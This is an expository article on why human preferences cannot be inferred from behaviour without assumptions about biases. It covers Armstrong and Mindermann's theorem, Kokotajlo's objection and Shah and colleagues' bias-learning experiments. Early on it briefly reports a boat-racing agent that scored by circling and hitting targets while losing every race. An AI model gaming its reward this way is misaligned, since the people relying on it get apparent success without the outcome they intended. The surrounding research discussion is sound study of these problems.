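# Impossibility results in value learning: why human biases cannot be inferred without assumptions

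## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants

Value learning is the area of artificial intelligence research where a machine works out what people want, instead of being given a finished goal by its programmers. The usual evidence is people's behaviour, such as the routes they drive, the products they buy, or which of two chatbot answers they pick. But people make mistakes, many of which follow a pattern. For example, they put off work they care about, or offer more for an object after hearing a high number. Anyone who infers wants from actions therefore has to decide which actions express a want and which are mistakes.

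Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants, even to an observer who knows everything the person would ever do. They also argued that favouring simple explanations does not solve the problem. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, accepted the proof and tested how well a machine could infer what a person wants from weak assumptions.

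### From actions back to wants

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward. Its designers supply a reward function, a rule that gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. Writing this rule by hand is risky. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a program trained on a boat-racing game that scored well by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets, but lost every race.

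Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backwards from observed behaviour to the reward function behind it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, for the case where the behaviour is optimal.

A machine could also copy people's behaviour without inferring a reward function, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this fails when the machine has to outperform people or work in new surroundings. *Inferring Human Values*, the Future of Life Institute's summary of a research grant to Owain Evans, gives the example that people often plan worse routes than Google Maps because they cannot compare as many paths. A navigation program that copied drivers would reproduce their detours. A program that inferred that drivers want to arrive soon could find a better route, but only if it treated the detours as errors rather than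 as a preference for scenic roads.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe this split in terms of a reward function and a planner. The planner is the process that turns the reward function into a policy, including the person's biases and errors. The policy is the full description of what the person would do in every situation. For example, a driver's reward function might favour short trips, but the driver takes a detour because their planner compares only a few familiar roads. An observer who wants to infer the reward function can see at best the policy, so they have to assume something about the planner.

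Ng and Russell assumed a perfect planner. Later researchers mostly softened this to Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in situation s, and β sets how reliably the person chooses actions with higher Q. If one of two roads home is better by one unit of reward, a driver with β = 0 takes it half the time, a driver with β = 1 about 73% of the time, and a driver with β = 3 about 95% of the time.

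The formula is still the standard one. Developers also use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes chatbots on people's choices between two answers. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026), developers typically fix β at one constant for all annotators, which in effect treats every choice of the worse answer as uniform random noise.

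### What goes wrong when the errors have a pattern

Steinhardt and Evans give an everyday example in a blog post on mistaken models in IRL. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, which lowers her utility by 1 unit, or relaxes. If she finishes, she gets a reward unknown to the observer, minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay. A perfectly rational Alice would do the task on the first day if she cared enough about it, and otherwise never. In the example, Alice waits until the last possible day, as people do.

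Steinhardt and Evans ran IRL on Alice's choices with two planners. One was optimal apart from random noise of unknown strength. After six days of procrastination, this version assigned very high probability to Alice not caring about the task. An assistant acting on that estimate would have removed the paper from her to-do list. When she finished on day nine, only extremely noisy choices could explain the whole sequence, so the estimate of her reward returned to roughly what it had been before any data.

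The other version allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to weigh immediate drawbacks and pleasures far more heavily than later ones. It never assigned a high probability to the possibility that Alice did not care.

Random errors average out as data accumulate, but a systematic bias is a departure from the best choice that recurs in the same direction. For a while, each further day of data therefore made the estimate that assumed only random errors more confident without making it more accurate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a method built on Boltzmann rationality still ranks policies correctly if its designers get β wrong, but that few other errors in its model of the person are safe. A method built on perfect optimality can rank policies wrongly if its model of the person contains any error.

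The natural fix is to include the right bias in the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this for a simulated eater who chose a donut shop on two outings and a vegetarian cafe on one. A model that treated errors only as random noise inferred a preference for donuts. The paper's model, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, put probability 0.59 on a preference for the cafe. Under that interpretation, the eater had set out for the cafe and given in to temptation on the way. The probability is modest, and it depends on the researchers having thought of temptation beforehand.

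### More data and more computing power

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2015 that the difficulty of learning a person's biases along with their wants does not come just from a lack of data or computing power. In what he called the "easy goal inference problem", a machine has unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano judged this problem "wide open", although it is far easier than anything a real system will face.

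Christiano's reason is that machine learning researchers ordinarily score a model by how well it predicts. A perfect predictor of a person, however, yields a perfect imitation of that person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, a machine needs to know which parts of the person's policy to discard, and predictive accuracy doesn't show which those are. This is why Christiano said that the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". He granted that a crude error model will do in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that it would do for designing a city or running a company.

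The blog post *Bias in rationality is much worse than noise* illustrates the same difficulty with a small calculation. A simplified person values a keyboard at $25, with random variation of about $5. If the person first hears the last two digits of their own social security number, the valuation moves a quarter of the way towards that number. Over many trials the digits average about 50, so the valuations average $31.25. With enough trials an observer can rule out plain noise around $25, but two explanations still fit the data equally well. The person may value the keyboard at $25 and have an anchoring bias, or may have no such bias and really want keyboards more after hearing a high number. More trials would make both explanations more precise but would not show which is correct.

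### The theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann proved the general version. In their setup, a planner p turns a reward function R into a policy p(R), which describes behaviour. The pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π when p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows π perfectly, so there is nothing left to learn by watching. By their Theorem 1, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

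The proof takes one line. Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function goes in; then p(R) = π.

The second half of the theorem, which is even more trivial, is that any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function. Observing behaviour therefore rules out only the planners that could not have produced it, and no reward functions.

More plausible planners cause the same problem as the one in the proof, which describes someone who would act the same way whatever they wanted. The result therefore matters even though nobody thinks people are like that. Suppose a person chooses cake over fruit, and the sofa over the gym on a free evening. Leaving ties aside, the person's preferences within these two pairs could run four ways, and all four are consistent with the choices.

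| What the person prefers | Planner that produces cake and sofa |
|---|---|
| Cake to fruit, sofa to gym | Fully rational |
| Cake to fruit, gym to sofa | Rational about food only |
| Fruit to cake, sofa to gym | Rational about exercise only |
| Fruit to cake, gym to sofa | Always chooses the worse option |

All four accounts predict the same behaviour, so no observation of the person's choices can favour one over another. But they call for different kinds of help. A machine that settled on the bottom row would clear the cake out of the kitchen and book a gym class, while one that settled on the top row would do neither.

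Assuming that the person does better than a coin flip at getting what they want rules out the always-wrong planner in the bottom row, but it doesn't determine which of the other three is correct. Someone who cares a great deal about cake and only mildly prefers the gym meets this requirement, and so does someone with a mild preference for fruit and a strong one for the sofa. A commenter on Armstrong's informal version of the argument, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, proposed a stronger requirement, that people do much better than chance. Armstrong argued in that discussion that a few obvious constraints exclude many reward functions without leaving a safe or reasonable one. Another commenter replied that there are many natural assumptions and that needing some is not a strong argument against IRL. Theorem 1 doesn't settle this disagreement, because it applies to an observer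 who makes no assumptions.

### Two older ambiguities

Researchers knew from the start that IRL does not return a unique answer, but Theorem 1 is a different result. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished the familiar causes of this non-uniqueness.

Some of the ambiguity is only in the scale used to measure rewards. Suppose a person's rewards for four outcomes are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and a rational person would behave identically under both lists in every environment. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability. It is harmless because both lists represent the same preferences.

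Amin and Singh use the term experimental unidentifiability for cases where the observer has seen too few environments. Someone who always takes the stairs in a building with a broken lift may like stairs or may have no choice, and an observer could find out by watching them in a building with a working lift. Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can place an optimal agent in any environment needs only a small, logarithmic number of experiments to recover the reward function as fully as theory permits. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch reached a similar result for noisily optimal agents, which need only be observed in sufficiently different environments or under two different rates of discounting the future.

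These remedies work because the researchers fixed the planner in advance. Without a fixed planner, a new environment brings new choices, each of which may have its own bias. Adding a third situation to the example, such as a choice between a novel and the television, raises the number of possible strict preference orderings from four to eight, and all eight fit the observed behaviour.

An observer can infer less from assumptions that do not fully specify the planner. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a person who is still discovering what they like. In one version, they assumed only that the person's average loss per step shrinks to zero over time. They proved that an observer can then learn which action is best, but that no method is guaranteed to recover how much the person values each option.

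### What the ignorance can cost

A machine that cannot identify the reward function can look for a policy that does tolerably well under every possible reward function, but for any policy it follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the maximum. Regret is the reward lost by following a policy instead of the best one for the true reward function. Everitt and colleagues proved this bound for agents that see a corrupted version of their reward, in the case where any corruption is possible. Armstrong and Mindermann applied it to IRL, where the corrupted signal is the human policy, a distorted version of the policy that would serve the person best.

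Suppose that in the cake example, the machine chooses the food and the evening on the person's behalf, and every option is worth between −1 and 1. At worst, it picks an option worth −1 over one worth 1 in both situations. That loses 2 each time, so the maximum regret is 4.

One reward function gives 1 to cake and sofa and −1 to fruit and gym, and its mirror image reverses the signs. A policy that earns x under one earns −x under the other. The best possible total is 2 under either, so the machine's two regrets are 2 − x and 2 + x. They add up to 4, so the larger is at least 2. Everitt and colleagues use the same mirror argument to prove their general bound for rewards between 0 and 1.

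Choosing at random meets the bound exactly. A machine that flips a fair coin in each situation loses at most 1 per situation on average, so its worst case is 2. Any fixed choice has a worst case of 4. For example, a machine that always serves cake and always picks the sofa loses 4 with a person who most wants fruit and the gym. For each of the other fixed choices, there is also a possible person with whom the machine loses 4.

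Armstrong and Mindermann consider only deterministic policies, which pick a single action for each situation, so their paper does not cover the coin-flipping machine. Everitt and colleagues allow random choice. If every situation offers at least two actions, the worst-case regret of a deterministic policy is the full maximum rather than half of it, because a reward function can assign −1 to each action the policy picks and 1 to all the others.

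Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that without assumptions about human rationality, attempts to optimise a person's reward function are "essentially futile". That is fair for an observer with no view about how people go wrong. But the bound concerns the worst case and does not show how likely that case is. Everitt and colleagues called their own result unsurprising, since they had allowed the observed reward to bear no relation to the true one.

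### Hume's gap

An observer needs prior probabilities over planners to judge one reward function more likely than another. The probability of seeing a policy π from a person with reward function R is a sum over all planners, each weighted by its prior probability. The observer cannot get these weights from the policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that the sum is undefined without them.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with an argument by the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that facts about what is do not imply conclusions about what ought to be unless one adds a further assumption. The person's behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". For example, we can observe that Alice wrote her paper on the ninth day. Calling the delay a mistake means judging that she should have written it sooner by her own standards, and someone has to assume what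 those standards are. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what counts as a preference or an error, which observation alone cannot supply.

People regularly infer what others want from their behaviour, and they often agree. Evans and colleagues showed participants the path of an eater who headed for the vegetarian cafe but ended up in a donut shop. The participants had seen the eater go to the cafe before, and they gave their highest ratings to the explanation that the eater had yielded to temptation. Theorem 1 applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour. A machine would need assumptions too, and the most neutral candidate is a preference for simpler explanations, which scientists commonly use in other work.

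## Whether preferring simple explanations solves the problem

In machine learning, a preference for simple explanations normally gets around results that look much like Theorem 1. According to one of these "no free lunch" theorems, every learning method gets 50% of unseen examples right on average across all possible yes-or-no classification problems. Suppose a program has seen ten "yes" labels in a row. Half of all possible continuations have "no" next, so the ten labels give it no reason to predict another "yes".

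Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that this average counts every possible dataset equally, and almost all possible datasets have no pattern. Real datasets do have patterns, which gives them low Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it in a fixed programming language. A million nines have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a million random digits need a program about as long as the list.

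A learner can use this measure by giving each hypothesis a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its complexity in bits, so that each additional bit halves the weight. Goldblum and colleagues show what the learner gains from this. With probability 1 − δ,

error on new examples ≤ error on seen examples + √((K · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where K is the complexity of the learned rule and n is the number of examples seen. For a rule of 1,000 bits and 100,000 examples, the error rate rises by at most about 6 percentage points on new examples, with 99% confidence. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) also shows that a prior of this kind provides a "free lunch".

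Researchers disagree about how much a preference for simplicity contributes to the success of learning methods. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, argues that the best-known universal prediction method succeeds because it gives some weight to every hypothesis in a very broad class, and that it is unclear what a preference for simplicity adds. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) finds that current explanations of why neural networks generalise appeal to the simplicity of the trained model without proving that simplicity leads to generalisation.

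In ordinary prediction, however, new data can correct a poor prior. New data cannot do this for an observer who already knows a person's whole policy, so the choice between the compatible planner-reward pairs depends only on the prior.

### Three degenerate pairs

For any policy π, Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate pairs, meaning pairs that reproduce the policy but give no useful information about what the person wants.

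The simplest pair combines the planner from the proof of Theorem 1, which produces the same policy for every reward function, with a reward of 0 for everything. The second pair uses a greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Its reward function gives 1 to the action that π takes in each situation and 0 to every other action. The third pair reverses the sign of every reward in the second and uses a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, so the two reversals cancel out.

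For the person who chooses cake over fruit and the sofa over the gym, the pairs look like this:

| Pair | Reward for cake, fruit, sofa, gym | How the planner chooses | What a machine maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Returns cake and sofa regardless of reward | Anything, since all outcomes are equal |
| Greedy planner, reward for following the policy | 1, 0, 1, 0 | Takes the highest reward | Serve cake and leave the evening free for the sofa |
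| Double negative of the greedy pair | −1, 0, −1, 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Serve fruit and book a gym class |

The greedy pair treats everything a person does as exactly what they wanted, including Alice's nine-day delay. This weakness is clear over a whole life, but with only two choices the pair could seem a fair description of someone who likes cake and the sofa. The person never makes a mistake under the greedy and indifferent pairs, and makes one at every step under the double negative. In a 2020 talk, Armstrong summarised the simplest explanations of human behaviour in the same way: people are fully rational, fully anti-rational, or have no preferences at all.

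### What Armstrong and Mindermann proved

The degenerate pairs are among the simplest pairs compatible with the policy π (Proposition 7). The shortest program that outputs a compatible pair needs only one more instruction, which runs the planner on the reward function, to produce π. A few more lines turn π into a degenerate pair. For example, the rule "return 1 if the action matches π, otherwise 0" gives the reward function for the greedy planner. The shortest program for each degenerate pair is therefore longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair by at most a constant c, the length of the added code.

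The proof requires a "reasonable" programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if these constructions, along with double negation, never add more than c bits, and reasonable if c seems intuitively low. Standard languages appear to qualify, since a greedy planner needs little more than a loop over the actions and a comparison. The condition is necessary because someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the intended pair and every other pair takes an enormously long program. The intended pair is the one that people would judge a reasonable account of the person's wants and mistakes.

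There is no agreed way to choose the language. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, quote Andrei Kolmogorov's doubt that anyone could choose non-arbitrarily. Kolmogorov expected the complexities given by reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Sterkenburg notes that for one particular sequence the difference between two languages "can be literally anything". As a sequence grows, the difference in complexity per symbol between the two languages shrinks towards zero, but this does not help an observer comparing several explanations of one fixed policy.

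Proposition 8 concerns the intended pair more directly. It states that any compatible pair and its double negative differ in complexity by at most c. The proof is that a short piece of code converts either pair into the other by reversing both signs.

Suppose that in the intended pair, the person prefers cake to fruit and the gym to the sofa, but gives in to the sofa in the evening. In the double negative, the person prefers fruit to cake and the sofa to the gym, but mistakenly chooses cake. Both pairs predict that the person will choose cake and the sofa. But a machine using the intended pair would serve cake and book a gym class, while one using the double negative would serve fruit and let the person stay on the sofa.

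Both propositions hold for any language that meets the condition, but they do not show that the intended pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. Proposition 7 would still hold if the intended pair were the simplest and the degenerate pairs were a few lines longer. Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, selects the wrong pair only if some degenerate pair is simpler than the intended one.

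### The conjecture that the intended pair is more complex

Armstrong and Mindermann state this missing step as Conjecture 9, that the intended pair's complexity is not close to the minimum among the compatible pairs. They call their arguments for it "mostly qualitative". A proof would need a formal definition of a reasonable account of what someone wants, and they observe that such a definition would probably solve the whole problem by itself.

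They first argue that an account of someone's biases needs a lot of detail. The keyboard example in the previous section reduced anchoring to a single number. A full account would have to explain why anchoring seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, give its strength for this particular person, and specify how far each choice falls short of the best one in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann compare spotting a bias, which people may find easy, to social skills, which feel simple but are very hard to program.

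They also argue that judgements of rationality depend on who makes them. In a 1984 study by Joan Miller, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviours in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An intended pair would therefore contain information about the people who judged it reasonable, as well as the information in the policy.

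This could add many bits or few. Picking one of 1,000 equally simple accounts takes about 10 bits. Picking one takes 1,000 bits if people's judgements vary independently on 1,000 yes-or-no questions about what counts as a mistake. That is plausible for a policy covering everything a person might do, but Armstrong and Mindermann do not estimate the number.

Armstrong and Mindermann's last argument is that philosophers, economists and machine learning researchers have looked for a simple rule that infers what a person wants from their behaviour, and none has succeeded. For example, economists' theory of revealed preference treats choices as rational, which often works as an approximation but implies that someone who fails at an achievable goal wanted to fail. They call this record indicative but not a proof.

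An earlier draft of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper assumed that a person's biases add more than 5C bits to the complexity of the policy, where C was a constant that the draft did not bound. An anonymous reviewer objected that C could be large and that the assumption lacked a justification, but later found the authors' explanation convincing and raised the paper's score. The published version presents the claim as a conjecture and still gives no figure for the constant.

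### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that none of this rules out what he called the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, that the intended pair is the shortest way to generate the policy π. Every degenerate pair contains a copy of π. If the shortest program for π works by running the intended planner on the intended reward function, every degenerate pair contains the intended pair plus some extra code. A search that started with the shortest programs would then find the intended pair first.

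This hypothesis is consistent with Proposition 7, and Kokotajlo argued that the arguments for Conjecture 9 do not refute it either. The intended pair may be very complex, but so is human behaviour, and what matters is whether the pair is more complex than the policy it generates. The pair contains information that the policy lacks, but so does every way of generating the policy, including the shortest. The search for a simple rule failed, but nobody has searched through programs in order of length.

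Kokotajlo also argued that the same reasoning would undermine physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, much as one explains behavior by combining a planner with a reward function. Physics also has degenerate alternatives. One has an empty universe as its initial condition and a single law that lists everything that happens. Another puts the whole history into the initial conditions and has laws that do nothing. Both are at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation, since the list of events can be generated from that explanation.

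These rivals give absurd answers to questions about what might have been. For example, the law that lists all events implies that history would have gone exactly as it did even if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet. Yet most people think that a preference for simplicity could in principle lead physicists to the right laws. Kokotajlo concluded that the argument against simplicity must be too strong, unless preferences differ from physical laws in some relevant way.

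Armstrong replied that physics is different because physicists need only to predict. His essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* illustrates this with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires. No experiment could separate this theory from Einstein's, so an engineer could use either one to make predictions. But when two sets of preferences predict the same human behaviour, the choice between them matters, because a machine that maximises one may act very differently from a machine that maximises the other.

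Kokotajlo answered that physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, which takes more than a record of actual events. But a policy already covers situations that never arise. A physicist with equally complete knowledge would know what follows from every initial condition and could answer the question about the launch codes without choosing between theories, whereas an observer with a complete policy would still have to choose a reward function. Armstrong is right about this difference, but it does not show that the intended pair is longer than the degenerate ones.

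Armstrong argued in *Preferences and biases, the information argument* that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their full policy. In the exchange with Kokotajlo, he compared two pairs of biases and preferences to two files, each zipped as tightly as possible. One file unzips to a picture and a blank page, and the other to the same picture and a second, complicated picture. If the second picture is at least partly independent of the first, the second file has to be larger.

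An accurate explanation of a person's behavior contains their policy and a complicated record of how far each choice falls short of what they want. The degenerate pairs also contain the policy, but they need almost no such record, because under them the person makes either no mistakes or the same mistake at every step.

Kokotajlo replied that this begs the question by assuming that the record of biases is independent of the policy. If the intended pair is the shortest way to generate the policy, then the shortest description of the policy already contains everything needed to describe the biases. Armstrong granted that a simple route from the policy to the biases might exist, but said that someone would have to show this and that the failure to find one so far is evidence against it. That last point is the historical argument again, and it is fairly weak here because no one has ever had a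 complete human policy to work from.

### How much a few bits matter

Suppose a double negation adds 10 bits and the intended pair is shorter than its negative. The prior weights then favour the intended pair by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann write that complexity "fails to distinguish" a reasonable reward function from its negative, but pairs of comparable complexity in their sense can still differ this much in prior weight. However, Proposition 8 does not establish which pair is shorter, and a 10-bit gap is small enough that another reasonable language could reverse it.

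If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true and a degenerate pair needs 50 additional bits, the intended pair is about 10¹⁵ times as probable as the degenerate one. But if the intended pair needs 1,000 more bits than a degenerate one, the degenerate pair is about 10³⁰¹ times as probable. Whether a preference for simplicity favors the intended pair therefore depends on Conjecture 9, and the low complexity of the degenerate pairs is not enough to decide it.

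A thousand bits is 125 characters of plain text, about the length of a long sentence, which is very little space for an account of which human choices are mistakes. Armstrong suggests in *Preferences and biases, the information argument* that a machine that already understood human concepts might need only a short instruction, such as "look through this collection of psychology research and take it as roughly true". Even that instruction takes about 630 bits as plain text. If the intended pair needed it and a degenerate pair needed only 50 bits of extra code, a preference for simplicity would overwhelmingly favor the degenerate pair.

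Kokotajlo himself suspected that simplicity is not enough. He expected the shortest program for someone's behaviour to have many components that do not divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. People would then have to debate which components a machine should serve and which it should try to improve on. Any instructions for settling this would make the intended planner-reward pair longer, so Conjecture 9 is more likely if he is right.

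Complexity cannot be measured directly. A working program shows that an object's complexity is at most the program's length, but, as Goldblum and colleagues note, no one can verify that a complexity is large. Conjecture 9 requires that no short program outputs the intended pair, and Kokotajlo's hypothesis requires that no much shorter program outputs the policy. The conjecture seems more likely to be true, but the case for it is an estimate of how much people would have to add to a policy, not a proof.

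### Changing the measure of simplicity

Kokotajlo thought a measure that also penalises slow programs might do better. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the indifferent planner would still be among the simplest options, because it takes about as long to run as the policy. They extend this result to the greedy pair and its double negative by assuming that a planner can read the code of its reward function.

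Other researchers suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, since each puts nearly all of its complexity in one of the two parts. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that degenerate pairs can be combined. For the cake-and-sofa person, a planner could be indifferent about food and greedy about evenings, with a reward function that gives 0 to both foods and 1 to the sofa. This pair spreads its complexity over both parts but is no more informative than the original three.

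Armstrong told Kokotajlo that two bits of information are enough to exclude the three degenerate pairs, but that others almost as bad would take their place. Excluding those as well would more or less mean defining the intended pair by hand. At the 2020 talk, the AI researcher Daniel Filan proposed a richer idea of preference, in which people are more inclined to choose what they prefer. That would exclude the indifferent planner and the double negative, but not the greedy planner, which always chooses what the person is assumed to prefer. Armstrong agreed that a richer idea is necessary and said that assumptions about how preferences lead to actions exclude huge numbers of possibilities, but not nearly enough.

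According to Armstrong, the intended pair nevertheless seems simple because people already have a theory of mind, a largely automatic sense of what others want and where they go wrong. Splitting behaviour into wants and mistakes is simple only with that theory. A programming language with human theory of mind built in could therefore make the intended pair short. But choosing that language for this reason would mean making a normative assumption, because the choice would settle in advance what counts as a mistake.

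## Learning biases from data under weak assumptions

Shah and colleagues accepted that a machine needs normative assumptions to learn what people want, and tried to use as few as possible. Earlier researchers had built particular biases into the planner, as Evans and colleagues did with temptation, but this approach works only if the researchers choose the right bias. Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a machine that accounts only for hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

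Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to learn a person's planner, including any biases, from behaviour. They then searched for the reward function that makes this planner reproduce what the person did.

### The assumptions

Assumption 1 is that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. A planner maps a task's layout and a reward function to a policy. Taken literally, the assumption excludes nothing, because a single planner could be a long list of tasks with a separate policy for each. The paper's first author, Rohin Shah, said on Filan's podcast AXRP that he could not define "the same way" formally. In the code, it means using one neural network for all the tasks. Neural networks tend towards simple rules, so Assumption 1 brings back a preference for simplicity, now for a planner that has to work in thousands of tasks.

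Assuming the same planner across tasks makes the indifferent planner from the previous section harder to fit, because it ignores the reward function and would have to memorise a policy for every task. But the assumption doesn't help rule out the double negative, because a planner that always seeks the lowest reward is as consistent across tasks as one that always seeks the highest, and about as simple.

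Shah and colleagues therefore tried adding each of two assumptions separately. Assumption 2a is that the person is close to optimal. Assumption 2b is that the machine knows the person's reward function for some of the tasks. Both are normative assumptions, since neither comes from watching behaviour.

Assumption 2b is roughly true in some situations, though it may seem to assume the answer. Filan mentioned economists who pay participants in lottery tickets. Two tickets double the chance of winning, so they are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who maximises expected utility.

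### A neural network that plans

The network imitates value iteration, a standard algorithm for finding the best policy. Value iteration starts with a value of zero for every situation and repeatedly applies the update

Vₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₙ(s′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of ending up in situation s′, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. Suppose that stepping onto the last square of a corridor earns 10 and ends the task, and that γ is 0.9. After one round, the neighbouring square has a value of 10, after two the square behind it has 9, and after three the next one has 8.1. The best policy is to walk towards the higher values.

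Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, observed that on a grid, each round of value iteration consists of operations that image-recognition networks already perform. The network combines each square's value with those of its neighbours, using the same weights across the grid, and keeps the highest result. Stacking these layers gives a value iteration network. Training can change the weights, so the network can also learn to plan badly. For example, if its weights understate the chance of slipping, it will plan routes too close to danger, as an overconfident person might.

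Researchers train such a network by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments that each improve the fit to the data. They can adjust the planner while holding the rewards fixed, or do the reverse.

Algorithm 1 relies on Assumptions 1 and 2b. It trains the planner on the tasks with known rewards until the planner reproduces the person's policies there. It then freezes the planner, including the biases it has learned, and adjusts the rewards in the other tasks until the planner's output matches the person's behaviour.

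Algorithm 2 relies on Assumptions 1 and 2a and works without known rewards. It simulates a perfectly rational agent in randomly generated tasks and trains the planner network to imitate that agent. It then uses the planner to make a first estimate of the person's rewards, and adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

In that last step, the planner starts close to optimal but nothing keeps it there, and the hope is that training will stop at a planner nearby. Filan asked why Shah had not penalised distance from the optimal planner instead, since the effect of a starting point depends on details such as how long training lasts. Shah replied that using the starting point was the first approach he had thought of and it seemed to work, and he agreed that a penalty would probably be easier to control.

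### The experiment

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithms on simulated people, called demonstrators. Each task was a 14×14 grid with walls and seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. A demonstrator could stay put or move in four directions, and a move sometimes slipped sideways. For each demonstrator, the machine received 8,000 policies. Algorithm 1 also received the rewards for 7,000 of them and had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. All results are averages over ten runs with different random seeds.

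One demonstrator was optimal and five were biased. The naive hyperbolic discounter set out for a large reward but stopped at a smaller one on the way, while the sophisticated one foresaw the temptation and took a detour around it. The myopic demonstrator considered only nearby rewards. The overconfident one underestimated the risk of slipping, and the underconfident one overestimated it. Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose actions according to the Boltzmann formula, for a total of twelve demonstrators.

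Shah and colleagues scored an inferred reward function by giving it to a perfect planner and measuring how much of the attainable true reward the resulting policy earned. They compared the algorithms with the two usual assumptions of IRL, that the demonstrator is optimal or Boltzmann-rational. To make the comparison fair, they implemented each assumption with the same kind of network, trained to imitate that type of agent.

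| Method | All 12 demonstrators | 6 without noise | 6 with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming optimality | 67.0% | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assuming Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 75% | 85% |
| Algorithm 1 (some rewards known) | 89.5% | 87% | 92% |
| Algorithm 2 (starts from optimal planner) | 86.4% | 87% | 86% |
| Algorithm 2 without that starting point | 2.6% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner instead of a network | 71.9% | 96% | 48% |

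On average, both algorithms beat both standard assumptions. But the last two columns, which average the paper's figures for individual demonstrators, suggest that this advantage has less to do with systematic biases than the overall averages imply. Assuming optimality does as well as learning the planner when there is no noise, and assuming Boltzmann rationality does nearly as well as Algorithm 2 when there is. An observer who knew only whether a demonstrator was noisy, and picked the standard assumption to match, would average 85.7%. Algorithm 2 therefore seems to have learned mostly how noisy the demonstrators were.

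Algorithm 1 clearly learned a bias for the noisy hyperbolic discounters. It recovered 98.5% of the reward for the naive one and 98.8% for the sophisticated one, while Algorithm 2 and the Boltzmann assumption both recovered between 74% and 78%. For the other demonstrators, the known rewards helped surprisingly little, and Algorithm 2 did better than Algorithm 1 on six of the twelve demonstrators overall. Shah and colleagues suspect that Algorithm 1 did worse because it did not start with an optimal planner.

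The scoring also hides some errors. Shah and colleagues point out that a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, even to an observer with the wrong model of how the demonstrator plans. A perfect planner can then go to that square and stay there, which earns most of the reward.

### Good predictions from useless rewards

Without the optimal starting point, Algorithm 2 recovered 2.6% of the attainable reward. That is about what a random reward function would earn, since the rewards and penalties in the grids roughly balance. Training found a planner-reward pair that fitted the behaviour, but a machine maximising that reward would have achieved almost nothing for the person. The paper gives the same 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators and does not explain why the scores were identical when the behaviour was so different.

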